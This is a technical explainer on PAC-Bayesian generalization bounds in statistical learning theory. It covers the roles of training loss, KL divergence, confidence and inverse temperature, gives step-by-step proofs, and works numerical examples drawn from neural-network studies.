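# PAC-Bayesian bounds: how training loss, KL divergence, confidence and inverse temperature determine their tightness

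## What a PAC-Bayesian bound promises

A PAC-Bayesian bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that uses training data to give a guarantee about new data. It applies to learning procedures that produce a probability distribution over predictors instead of a single predictor, and it gives an upper limit on the average error of a predictor drawn from that distribution. The limit is the error on the training data plus a penalty, which grows as the learned distribution moves further from one chosen before seeing the data, and as the user accepts a smaller chance that the guarantee fails. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term that goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. "Bayes" refers to the two distributions, which are called the prior and the posterior, as in Bayesian statistics.

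### Training loss and risk

A learner has a sample S of n labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", drawn independently from one source. A predictor h maps a photograph to a label. A loss function gives each prediction a score between 0 and 1. The most common choice, the 0–1 loss, gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The training loss r̂(h), or empirical risk, is the average loss of h on the n examples. The risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a new example from the same source. Under the 0–1 loss, r̂(h) is the fraction of mistakes on the sample, and R(h) is the probability of a mistake on a new photograph. The learner can compute r̂(h) from the sample but can't compute R(h) without knowing the source exactly.

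If the learner chooses h before seeing the sample, r̂(h) is an unbiased estimate of R(h). Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, points out that this fails once the learner uses the sample to pick the predictor, because the choice then depends on the same random examples as the training error. For example, if 100 classifiers all guess at random, each has a risk of exactly 0.5. On 1,000 examples, their training errors have a standard deviation of about 0.016, and the lowest is typically about 0.46, though that classifier's risk is still 0.5.

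The gap between training and test error can be much larger for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network on images with random binary labels, so the images gave no information about the labels. Its training error was 0.007 and its test error was 0.508.

### One predictor, then many

The simplest guarantee covers one predictor that the learner fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits the probability that R(h) exceeds r̂(h) by more than s to e^(−2ns²). Set this probability equal to a number δ, solve for s, and the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

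R(h) ≤ r̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The confidence parameter δ is the probability that the sample is so unrepresentative that the inequality fails. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is 0.039.

The same calculation applies to held-out data, because a predictor trained without those examples can be treated as fixed in advance with respect to them. *Basics of generalization theory*, a chapter of Princeton course notes, acknowledges that held-out data is enough for estimating the error, and describes bounds as a way to understand how the choice of architecture, algorithm and training data makes a predictor generalise.

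For a choice among M predictors, the inequality has to hold for all of them at once. The chance that at least one of M events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so the learner allows each predictor a failure probability of δ/M. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the M predictors then satisfies

R(h) ≤ r̂(h) + √( ln(M/δ) / 2n ),

including whichever one the data later favour. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, works an example with M = 100 classifiers, n = 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a best training error of 0.26. The gap is just under 0.062, which certifies a risk below 0.322. In the case of the hundred guessers, the same gap on top of a lucky 0.46 gives 0.522, safely above the true 0.5. Because M enters through a logarithm, choice is cheap at this scale: a million classifiers would raise the gap only to 0.092.

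The ln M term becomes very large for neural networks. Alquier's second example is a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, which reads greyscale images of 100 × 100 pixels and has weights that can only be −1 or +1. It has 1,000,100 weights, so M is 2 to the power 1,000,100 and ln M is about 693,000. With 10,000 training images and a training error of zero, the formula gives an upper bound of about 5.9 on the error rate. (Alquier's tutorial prints 13.58 because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is true but gives no information. Such a bound is called vacuous. A million images would lower the bound to 0.59, which is still above the 0.5 error rate of a coin flip, and a gap of 0.1 would take about 35 million images.

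### Randomised predictors, priors and posteriors

Nothing in the union bound requires equal shares. The learner can write down, before seeing the sample, a probability P(h) for each predictor and allow h a failure probability of δ·P(h). The shares still add up to δ. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, gives the resulting inequality, which holds for all h together with probability at least 1 − δ:

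R(h) ≤ r̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

A predictor with P(h) = 1/2 has a penalty of ln 2, about 0.7, instead of ln M, while one to which the learner gave a chance of one in a million has a penalty of 13.8. The distribution P, called the prior, is the learner's guess about which predictors will fit. The inequality holds however bad the guess is, but a bad guess makes the bound higher.

This scheme fails for most modern predictors because their weights are real-valued. A smooth prior gives each single weight setting a probability of zero, so ln(1/P(h)) is infinite. PAC-Bayesian theory avoids this by having the learner output a second distribution Q over predictors, called the posterior, and draw a fresh h from Q for each prediction. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, this randomised predictor is a network whose weights are drawn at random for every evaluation. R(Q) denotes the average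 of R(h) when h is drawn from Q, and r̂(Q) denotes the same average of the training loss.

For the price of choosing Q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence takes the place of ln(1/P(h)):

KL(Q‖P) = average over h drawn from Q of ln( Q(h) / P(h) ).

With continuous weights, Q(h) and P(h) are probability densities. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when Q and P are the same distribution. It is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In a finite class with equal prior shares, a posterior that puts everything on one predictor has KL = ln M, the same term as in the union bound. A posterior spread evenly over K of the M predictors has KL = ln(M/K). For M = 100 and K = 25 that is 1.4 nats, compared with 4.6 for a single predictor, so a learner who finds many predictors about equally good gets a tighter bound by keeping them all than by picking one. In the continuous case the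 posterior has to be spread out, because, as *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) notes, a posterior concentrated on one function has infinite divergence from a prior that gives single functions no mass.

The terms "prior" and "posterior" are a little misleading here. Unlike in Bayesian statistics, the posterior need not follow from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule, and the conclusions do not depend on the prior being a sensible description of the world. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) describes the prior as an analytical device that the learning algorithm may or may not use, and the posterior as unrestricted. The only firm rule is that the learner must choose the prior P without the data on which the bound is evaluated.

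The bound applies to the average risk R(Q), so an individual predictor drawn from Q may have a risk above the bound. If the loss is convex, as squared error is, the predictor that averages the outputs of all the h in Q has a risk no greater than R(Q), so the bound covers it too. The 0–1 loss is not convex, so for a classifier the bound is most simply read as applying to the average over draws.

### The fixed-λ bound

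With these pieces the central statement fits on one line. Fix a prior P, a confidence parameter δ between 0 and 1 and a positive number λ, all before seeing the sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ r̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ.

Alquier takes this bound essentially from a preprint by Catoni and proves it in a few lines from Hoeffding's inequality. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses it as a common example of a PAC-Bayesian bound and notes that others have roughly the same structure.

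Three of the terms are familiar by now: the training loss r̂(Q), the complexity price KL(Q‖P)/λ and the confidence price ln(1/δ)/λ. The number λ is the inverse temperature, a name from statistical mechanics, where the same kind of exponential weighting describes particles at a given temperature. A large λ makes the KL and confidence terms small. It would be tempting to make λ enormous, and the fourth term, λ/(8n), is there to stop this. It is the fluctuation term, an allowance for sampling noise in a loss between 0 and 1, and it grows in proportion to λ. (For a loss between 0 and C it is λC²/(8n).)

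The bound includes older guarantees as special cases. If M predictors have equal prior weight and Q puts all its weight on one of them, then KL = ln M and the two penalties are λ/(8n) and ln(M/δ)/λ. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at λ = √(8n·ln(M/δ)), where it is √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)). In Alquier's example of 100 classifiers, this λ is about 247, and each penalty contributes 0.031 to the gap of 0.062. The learner can compute this λ in advance because it depends only on M, n and δ. When the KL divergence varies with the posterior, the best λ depends on the data, and the learner cannot choose it afterwards without adding a further penalty to the bound.

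With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the bound holds for every posterior Q simultaneously. A learner can therefore try a thousand different Q on the same sample and report the one with the lowest bound, and the failure probability is still at most δ. McAllester observes that a learner who searches only some of the possible predictors can still give a guarantee for the one selected.

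The learner can compute the right-hand side because everything in it depends on the sample or on the learner's own choices. Alquier calls this an empirical bound, as opposed to an oracle bound, which compares the learner's risk with the lowest risk any allowed predictor could reach, plus a remainder that shrinks as n grows. That lowest risk is unknown, so an oracle bound can't be used to compute a certificate. But a certificate of 0.12 doesn't show whether more data would help or whether 0.12 is the best this set of predictors can do, and an oracle bound helps answer that question.

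Papers use different notation, so their formulas need converting before they can be compared. Alquier writes π, ρ and ε for P, Q and δ. In other papers, λ may be the reciprocal of the λ used here, or this λ divided by n.

### Origins

Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997) gave the first guarantee of this type in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*. According to Shawe-Taylor's slides *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, it was based on the volume of the largest sphere that fits inside the set of predictors consistent with the training data, and it depended on the dimension of the space. The prior-weighted inequality for a countable list of predictors comes from *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998). *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) extended the theory to general, possibly continuous, sets of predictors. According to the journal version of *Some PAC-Bayesian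 Theorems* (1999), the motive was to let a prior carry information about the expected setting while the guarantee holds for any source of independent, identically distributed examples.

From 2003, Catoni developed the version with an explicit inverse temperature and proved the first PAC-Bayesian oracle bounds. The subject stayed fairly specialised until Dziugaite and Roy applied it to neural networks with millions of weights. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) credits their work, together with later work by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, with making the theory popular for such networks.

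### Vacuous, loose and tight

A bound is tight when its ceiling is close to the true risk. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds were neither vacuous nor tight. On a two-class version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their ceilings on the test error ranged from 16% to 22%, while the error on held-out data was around 3%. That was remarkable for networks with far more weights than training examples, but the ceilings were still at least five times too high. For one network, the randomised training error was 0.028, the randomised test error 0.034, the KL divergence 5,144 nats and the ceiling 0.161, computed with a sharper form of the bound. On the random labels, where the true error is one half, the ceiling was 1.352. That is vacuous, as it should be, since any ceiling well below one half would have been false.

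This example uses round numbers close to theirs: n = 60,000 examples, a randomised training error of 0.02, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05. The learner fixes λ = 60,000 in advance. The fixed-λ bound is then calculated as follows.

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | r̂(Q) | 0.0200 |
| KL term | 5,000 / 60,000 | 0.0833 |
| Confidence term | ln(20) / 60,000 | 0.00005 |
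| Fluctuation term | 60,000 / 480,000 | 0.1250 |
| Ceiling on R(Q) | sum | 0.228 |

The bound guarantees an average error of at most 22.8% for a predictor that errs on 2% of its training examples. Requiring 95% confidence barely loosens the bound here. The fluctuation term is the largest, but a smaller λ would reduce it only by raising the KL term, and λ has to be this large because the KL divergence is 5,000 nats. A single predictor fixed before seeing the data would have a KL divergence of zero, and the same 60,000 examples would then limit the gap between its training loss and risk to 0.005.

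## Why the bound has these terms: the proof step by step

This proof of the fixed-λ bound follows Alquier. It controls one random number, which depends on the sample, the prior and λ, and each penalty in the bound comes from one step of the proof. E_S is the average over samples drawn from the source, and E_P and E_Q are averages over a predictor h drawn from P and Q respectively.

### One predictor: Hoeffding's lemma

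Let h be a predictor fixed before the sample is drawn. A sample is bad if the training loss r̂(h) is much lower than the risk R(h). To show that bad samples are rare, the proof considers the average of e^(λ(R(h) − r̂(h))) over all samples. The exponential is very large on bad samples, so if the average is moderate, there can't be many of them. The parameter λ sets how much weight bad samples get in this average.

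Write ℓᵢ for the loss of h on example i. Then λ(R(h) − r̂(h)) is the sum of n terms (λ/n)(R(h) − ℓᵢ), and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Because the examples are independent, the average of this product equals the product of the averages. Hoeffding's lemma limits each factor. If a random number U always lies in an interval of length 1, then for every t

E[ e^(t(U − E[U])) ] ≤ e^(t²/8).

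To prove it, let ψ(t) be the logarithm of the left-hand side. Both ψ(0) and its slope ψ′(0) are zero. The second derivative ψ″(t) is the variance of U after reweighting each value u in proportion to e^(tu). A random variable confined to an interval of length 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, the variance of a fair coin with values 0 and 1. So ψ″(t) ≤ 1/4, and integrating twice gives ψ(t) ≤ t²/8.

With U = −ℓᵢ and t = λ/n, each factor is at most e^(λ²/(8n²)), and the product of n of them gives

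E_S[ e^(λ(R(h) − r̂(h))) ] ≤ e^(λ²/(8n)).

Dividing this exponent by λ at the end of the proof gives the fluctuation term λ/(8n). The 8 comes from the fair coin's variance of 1/4, which the lemma uses for every predictor, however accurate. For a predictor that errs on 2% of new examples, with λ = n, the exact logarithm of each factor is 0.0073, while the lemma's upper bound is 0.125. This gap is why the fluctuation term was the largest entry in the example with 60,000 images, and sharper forms of the bound remove much of it.

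### Averaging over the prior

The inequality holds for each h separately, so it also holds on average over h drawn from P. The exponential is always positive, so the two averages, over predictors and over samples, can change places. After moving the constant to the left, the result is a statement about one number for each sample:

Z(S) = E_P[ e^(λ(R(h) − r̂(h)) − λ²/(8n)) ],  with E_S[ Z(S) ] ≤ 1.

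Z(S) is large when the sample makes many predictors favoured by P look much better than they are. The learner can't compute it, because it depends on the unknown risks, but its average over samples is at most 1. This step adds no term to the bound, but it requires P and λ to be the same for every sample.

### From the prior to every posterior

Z(S) is an average over the prior, and the learner wants a statement about the posterior. The Donsker–Varadhan formula connects them. For any bounded function f of the predictor,

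ln E_P[ e^(f(h)) ] = the maximum over all Q of ( E_Q[ f(h) ] − KL(Q‖P) ).

Alquier credits the case of finitely many predictors to Kullback and the general case to Donsker and Varadhan. The proof needs only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. This fact follows from the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, since

−KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ln(P(h)/Q(h)) ] ≤ E_Q[ P(h)/Q(h) ] − 1 ≤ 0.

Now define a tilted version of the prior, G(h) = P(h)·e^(f(h)) / E_P[e^f]. Putting G into the definition of the divergence and splitting the logarithm gives

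KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[f] + ln E_P[e^f].

The left-hand side is at least zero, so E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) is at most ln E_P[e^f] for every Q, with equality when Q = G. This completes the proof.

A case with two predictors shows the trade-off between a large E_Q[f] and a small KL(Q‖P). Let P give each predictor a probability of one half, and let f be 0 for one and 2 for the other. Then ln E_P[e^f] ≈ 1.434. If Q equals P, the divergence is zero and E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) is 1. Putting all of Q on the predictor with f = 2 gives 2 − ln 2 ≈ 1.307. The tilted prior, which assigns that predictor a probability of about 0.88, yields exactly ln E_P[e^f].

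For the bound, set f(h) = λ(R(h) − r̂(h)). Every posterior Q then satisfies

λ(R(Q) − r̂(Q)) ≤ λ²/(8n) + KL(Q‖P) + ln Z(S).

The inequality in this step holds for every sample, not just with high probability, and for all Q at once. It becomes an equality when Q is proportional to P(h)·e^(λ(R(h) − r̂(h))), which favours the predictors whose training loss most understates their risk. No sensible learner would choose that posterior, but the bound must hold for it too, which is probably one reason the bound is loose for the posteriors that learners do use.

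van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, reaches the same inequality by reweighting. An average over P becomes an average over Q if each predictor carries an extra factor P(h)/Q(h), which is e raised to the power −ln(Q(h)/P(h)). The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) under Q is KL(Q‖P). On this route the KL term is the average logarithm of the correction for drawing from Q instead of P. Without Jensen's inequality, the same argument gives a guarantee for one predictor drawn once from the posterior. In that version, which Alquier also states, ln(Q(h)/P(h)) for the drawn h replaces the KL divergence, and the failure probability covers both the draw of the sample and the draw of h.

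### Markov's inequality and the finished bound

Only ln Z(S) remains unknown. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative random number can be large: it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ times its average. The average of Z(S) is at most 1, so with probability at least 1 − δ the sample has Z(S) ≤ 1/δ, and therefore ln Z(S) ≤ ln(1/δ). Inserting this and dividing by λ gives

R(Q) ≤ r̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ

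for every Q at once.

The confidence term, ln(1/δ), comes from Markov's inequality alone. Alquier also proves a version that instead uses Jensen's inequality to show that the average of ln Z(S) is at most zero. This version has no ln(1/δ) term, but it bounds only the risk averaged over samples, not the risk for the particular sample that the learner has.

### Why the costs add

Before the proof takes logarithms, the three costs are factors in a product. On a sample with Z(S) ≤ 1/δ,

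e^(λ(R(Q) − r̂(Q))) ≤ e^(λ²/(8n)) × e^(KL(Q‖P)) × 1/δ.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. For the earlier example, with n = λ = 60,000, a KL divergence of 5,000 nats and δ = 0.05, the sum is as follows.

| Source | Factor | Logarithm | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's lemma | e^(λ²/(8n)) | λ²/(8n) | 7,500 |
| Change from P to Q | e^(KL(Q‖P)) | KL(Q‖P) | 5,000 |
| Markov's inequality | 1/δ | ln(1/δ) | 3 |
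| Total | | | 12,503 |

Dividing 12,503 by 60,000 gives the gap of 0.208 between training loss and ceiling.

The addition depends on having started with an exponential. Alquier describes another bound that assumes only that the loss has a variance of at most κ:

R(Q) ≤ r̂(Q) + √( κ(1 + χ²(Q‖P)) / (nδ) ).

Here χ² is the chi-square divergence, which averages the square of Q(h)/P(h) under P and subtracts 1. The divergence and confidence terms now multiply each other. For 100 equally likely classifiers and a posterior concentrated on one of them, 1 + χ² is 100. With n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and κ = 1/4, the gap is 0.71, compared with 0.062 from the exponential route. Alquier notes that later work greatly improved the dependence on δ. Catoni similarly explains that the KL divergence appears with exponential inequalities because the logarithm of an average exponential is its Legendre transform. The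 Donsker–Varadhan formula is an instance of this standard pairing in convex analysis.

### What may depend on the data

The posterior Q may depend on the data in any way, because Z(S) doesn't contain Q. Since ln Z(S) is already a maximum over Q, applying Markov's inequality to Z(S) gives a single failure event, Z(S) > 1/δ, for all posteriors. Applying it to each posterior separately would give a different failure event for each one, and with infinitely many posteriors those events could together cover every sample. Some presentations apply Markov's inequality before the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which makes no difference because the formula holds for each sample.

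The prior, unlike the posterior, cannot depend on the sample. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, as in Dziugaite and Roy's random-label experiment, so that every predictor has a risk of 0.5 on new photographs. After seeing 60,000 labelled photographs, a learner builds a predictor that looks up the label of any photograph in the sample and answers "cat" to everything else. Its training loss is zero. If the learner then puts all the weight of both the prior and the posterior on this predictor, the KL divergence is also zero, and with λ = 1,199 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives an upper bound of 0.005 on the risk. The true risk is 0.5, so the bound fails on every sample, when it should fail on at most one in twenty.

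The proof fails at the step that exchanges the averages. Hoeffding's lemma applies to a predictor that stays fixed while the sample varies, but here a separate predictor is built to fit each sample. As a result, Z(S) is about e^597 on every sample, although its average should be at most 1.

The bound holds for the same learner if the prior is chosen without seeing the sample. Let P be uniform over every possible labelling of a large pool of photographs, and let Q be uniform over the labellings that agree with the sample. If the 60,000 photographs are all different, each observed label halves the number of remaining candidates, so KL(Q‖P) = 60,000 × ln 2, about 41,589 nats. With the best λ, which can be computed beforehand in this case, the bound is 0.589, above the true risk of 0.5. A prior built from a separate batch of examples would also be valid, because the exchange of averages only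 requires the prior to be independent of the examples used to compute r̂.

The same restriction applies to λ. For each fixed λ, Z(S) has an average of at most 1, but the largest Z(S) over many values of λ can have a much higher average. The bound for each value can fail with probability up to δ, so if a learner tries k values and reports the best, the guarantee can fail with probability up to kδ unless the bound accounts for the choice.

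### Losses without a ceiling

Alquier points out that the proof needs a bounded loss and independent examples only to apply Hoeffding's inequality. Any other upper bound on the average exponential can replace it, and that bound need hold only on average over the prior, not for each predictor. If the examples are independent but have different distributions, the proof still works with R(h) defined as the average expected loss over the n examples, which is how Catoni defines the risk.

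For an unbounded loss, the simplest replacement is to assume that the average of e^(t(U − E[U])) is at most e^(Ct²) for some constant C. Such losses are called sub-Gaussian because their extreme values are at least as rare as those of a bell curve. The fluctuation term then becomes λC/n. (Alquier's theorem has C² here, which doesn't match the tutorial's definition of C.) A loss in [0,1] has C = 1/8, so the term is again λ/(8n). A normally distributed loss with variance σ² has C = σ²/2.

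For a non-negative loss, even weaker assumptions are enough, because the proof only requires control of samples whose training loss falls well below the expected loss. Van Erven uses the inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, valid for x ≥ 0, to obtain a fluctuation term of λ/(2n) times the expected squared loss. This allows rare, very large losses as long as the expected squared loss is finite. In his doctoral thesis, Alquier caps the loss at n/λ, treats the capped part as bounded, and adds the expected excess over the cap. Both the expected squared loss and the expected excess depend on the unknown source, so the learner has to assume values for them to compute the bound.

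### Dependent data

In a time series, today's observation depends on yesterday's, so the average of a product no longer equals the product of the averages. Alquier and Wintenberger handled this for weakly dependent series with Rio's version of Hoeffding's inequality. Bounds for dependent data usually contain coefficients that measure how fast the dependence decays as observations get further apart. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present one. According to *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025), the Markov chain bounds of Fard and colleagues (2011) and Banerjee and colleagues (2021) both depend on coefficients that are unknown in practice.

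In *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, Banerjee and Alquier (October 2026) avoid most of this for processes that start afresh at random times. One of their examples is a queue in which every customer needs two time slots of service. The queue's length depends on its past in a complicated way, but each time the queue empties, its future is independent of everything before. The cycles between these moments are therefore independent, and the dependence within a cycle can take any form.

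In place of Hoeffding's lemma, the proof compares the total loss in each cycle with the cycle's length times R(h). The difference has mean zero and is never larger than the cycle's length. Because cycles can be very long, the proof sets aside those above a cutoff. The number of cycles in n observations is also random, so the proof multiplies exponentials cycle by cycle and stops at the first cycle to end after observation n. Corrections to the exponentials keep the expected value of the running product from rising above its starting value of 1. The product at the stopping point has an expected value of at most 1, just as Hoeffding's lemma gives for independent data. The proof then averages over P, changes to Q and applies Markov's inequality as before.

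When the cycles are short compared with n/λ, the new fluctuation term is approximately λ/(2n) times the sum of the squared cycle lengths divided by the sum of the lengths. If every cycle has length k, this is λk/(2n), as if the sample contained n/k independent examples instead of n. Banerjee and Alquier also prove that, when the mean cycle length is m, no estimator can improve on the corresponding error scale of √(m/n) by more than a constant factor.

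The learner must be able to observe when each cycle ends. One term in the bound remains unknown, the expected contribution of cycles longer than the cutoff. If long cycles are exponentially rare, this term is of order (ln n)/n, well below the main term of order 1/√n. If the probability of a cycle longer than t falls only like t^(−α), with α between 1 and 2, the unknown term can be as large as the rest of the bound. It is the same for every predictor, so a learner can ignore it when choosing a posterior, but a certificate that omits it is not a strict guarantee for a finite sample.

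### A continuous union bound, and more

van Erven reads the whole result as a union bound extended to continuous sets of predictors. For a countable set the connection is easy to see. Z(S) is then a sum of positive terms, one for each predictor, each equal to P(h) times an exponential. If the sum is at most 1/δ, so is every term in it. Taking the logarithm of one term gives

λ(R(h) − r̂(h)) ≤ λ²/(8n) + ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ),

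which is the earlier union bound with unequal shares, for a fixed λ.

Bounding the whole sum gives a tighter result than bounding each term separately. Suppose 25 of 100 equally weighted predictors have the same gap between risk and training loss. Their 25 terms can add up to at most 1/δ, so the exponential in each can be at most 4/δ, whereas the union bound allows 100/δ. The logarithm of 4 is the 1.4 nats found earlier for a posterior spread over 25 of 100 predictors. The union bound counts the failures of similar predictors separately, although they tend to happen on the same samples, and van Erven calls it "quite crude" for such predictors.

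In a passage that Alquier quotes, Catoni answers critics who held that the PAC-Bayesian approach adds nothing essential to elementary union bounds. Catoni defends the value of spread-out priors and posteriors and points to two refinements that "could hardly be obtained with the only help of union bounds". Local bounds use a prior concentrated on low-risk predictors. This is legitimate because the risk doesn't depend on the sample, but the learner then has to estimate the divergence from an unknown prior. Relative bounds apply the proof to the difference between a predictor's loss and the best predictor's loss, which cancels much of the noise common to both. Catoni's claim seems too strong for finite sets of predictors, where a union bound with suitable unequal shares of the failure probability achieves much of the same gain. It is more convincing for continuous sets, where a union bound requires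 first replacing the set with a finite grid and controlling the resulting error, while the Donsker–Varadhan step works without change.

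## The training-loss term and the form of the bound

The fixed-λ bound adds a gap to the training loss r̂(Q), and the size of that gap does not depend on the training loss. Learners with training losses of 0.02 and 0.30 get the same gap if their KL divergences are equal. This wastes information, because a loss near zero fluctuates less from sample to sample than a loss near one half. Under the 0–1 loss, the training error of a fixed predictor with risk p is an average of n coin flips, with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). For n = 60,000, that is 0.0020 if p is 0.5 but only 0.0006 if p is 0.02. Sharper bounds account for this difference, so their gap also depends on the training loss.

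### The loss of a noisy predictor

The training loss in the bound is an average over predictors drawn from Q. For a neural network, Q is usually a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, so each draw adds noise to every weight, which can increase the loss. In *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) trained small networks on handwritten digits by minimising PAC-Bayesian bounds. In one case, networks drawn from Q had a test error of 16.3%, while the network with the average weights had 9.6%.

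The noise raises the training loss more when the loss is more sharply curved around the trained weights. Near a minimum, the loss rises by roughly ½a·x² when one weight moves by x, where a is the curvature in that direction. Independent noise with standard deviation s then raises the average loss by about ½s² times the sum of the curvatures. With 1,000 weights, s = 0.1 and a curvature of 0.01 in every direction, the increase is 0.05. At a flatter minimum with a curvature of 0.001, it is 0.005. Larger noise usually brings the posterior closer to the prior, so at a flat minimum the learner can reduce the KL term with little increase in training loss. Alquier gives this as one reason for the success of Dziugaite and Roy's bounds, since stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to end at flat minima.

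No formula gives r̂(Q) for a deep network, so the learner has to estimate it by sampling. García-Pérez and colleagues drew 150,000 networks from each posterior. The binary kl can also bound the error of this estimate.

### The binary kl and the kl bound

The binary kl compares two coins, one that lands heads with probability q and one that does so with probability p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)).

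The binary kl, kl(q‖p), is the KL divergence between two coins with biases q and p, so it is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, shows that if a predictor has risk p, the probability that it errs on exactly a fraction q of n examples lies between e^(−n·kl(q‖p))/(n+1) and e^(−n·kl(q‖p)). The binary kl therefore gives the rate at which a misleading training error becomes less likely as n grows.

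Suppose the training error on 1,000 examples is 0.03 below the risk. If the risk is 0.50, kl(0.47‖0.50) is 0.0018, and the upper limit on the probability of a training error at least this far below the risk is about 0.17. If the risk is 0.05, kl(0.02‖0.05) is 0.0121, and the limit is about five in a million. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of about 0.17 in both cases.

For a single predictor h fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, kl(r̂(h)‖R(h)) is at most ln(1/δ)/n whenever the training loss is below the risk. The same inequality bounds the error from estimating r̂(Q) with networks sampled from Q. If 150,000 draws from Q have an average training loss of 0.02, then r̂(Q) is at most 0.0211, except with probability 0.01, which must be added to δ.

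The PAC-Bayesian version is the kl bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(r̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ b, where b = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n.

Langford and Seeger proved the first version of this bound in 2001, and Maurer reduced its extra term to ln(2√n) in 2004. The bound is looser because of this term, but it doesn't require choosing λ.

The bound limits the risk only indirectly, so the learner has to invert it. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes how to do this by fixing q at the training loss and finding the largest p for which the binary kl(q‖p) is at most b. As p rises from q towards 1, kl(q‖p) rises continuously from zero, so it crosses b only once. The crossing point has no simple formula, but a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the search interval.

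In the running example (n = 60,000, training loss 0.02, KL divergence 5,000 nats, δ = 0.05), b is 0.0835. The binary kl is 0.099 at p = 0.15, which is above b, and 0.074 at p = 0.125, which is below it. Repeatedly halving the interval between these two values of p gives p = 0.134. This upper bound on the risk is tighter than the 0.228 given by the fixed-λ bound for the same data, prior and posterior.

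The definition printed in Alquier's tutorial reverses the order of the arguments and would give about 0.100 here, a value the theorem doesn't justify.

At the solution, raising the training loss by 0.001 raises the ceiling by 0.0021. About half of this increase is the added training loss itself, and the rest is a wider gap between the training loss and the ceiling. Raising b by 0.001 raises the ceiling by 0.0010. An extra 0.001 of training loss, or 60 more errors on the 60,000 images, therefore raises the ceiling as much as about 122 more nats of KL divergence. Under the fixed-λ bound with λ = 60,000, it raises the bound as much as 60 more nats.

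### Explicit forms

An explicit formula is easier to read than a numerical inverse and easier to use in a proof. Most of the published ones come from replacing the binary kl by something smaller that can be solved for p. One calculation produces several of them. As t rises above q, the slope of kl(q‖t) is

(t − q) / (t(1 − t)),

and kl(q‖p) is the area under this slope between q and p. The denominator is the variance of a coin with probability t. Replacing it with something larger gives a lower limit on the binary kl, and so a valid but looser bound on the risk.

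The variance of a coin is never more than 1/4. Using that value throughout gives Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², and the square-root form

R(Q) ≤ q + √(b/2), with q = r̂(Q).

Apart from the ln(2√n) term, this bound is essentially the fixed-λ bound at its best λ. It gives 0.224 in the running example. The gap no longer depends on the training loss, because the bound uses the variance of a fair coin for every predictor.

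Between q and p, the variance t(1 − t) is also at most p. This gives a refined Pinsker inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), so that p ≤ q + √(2pb). Solving the quadratic for p gives q + b + √(b² + 2qb). Splitting the square root then gives the form that Tolstikhin and Seldin published in 2013:

R(Q) ≤ q + √(2qb) + 2b.

(Alquier's tutorial prints this bound with 2n in place of n inside b, which makes the result too small.)

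Thiemann, Igel, Wintenberger and Seldin took another route from the same inequality. For any γ between 0 and 2, √(2pb) is at most γp/2 + b/γ. Putting this into p ≤ q + √(2pb) and collecting the terms in p gives

R(Q) ≤ q/(1 − γ/2) + b/(γ(1 − γ/2)).

The original paper uses λ for the parameter γ, but this parameter's scale is unrelated to that of the inverse temperature used here. The learner may choose γ after seeing the data, because the kl bound implies the inequality for every γ at once. For a fixed γ, the right-hand side is a weighted sum of the training loss and the KL divergence, which makes it easy to minimise. In the running example, the best γ is about 0.90 and the bound is 0.205. At the best γ, the formula always equals q + b + √(b² + 2qb), so its only advantage over the quadratic is convenience.

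García-Pérez and colleagues add two explicit inversions. One uses t(1 − t) ≤ p(1 − q) for t between q and p. This improves the refined Pinsker inequality by a factor of 1 − q, which amounts to replacing b by (1 − q)b in the quadratic solution. The gain is small when the training loss is small. In the example, the bound is 0.202 instead of 0.205.

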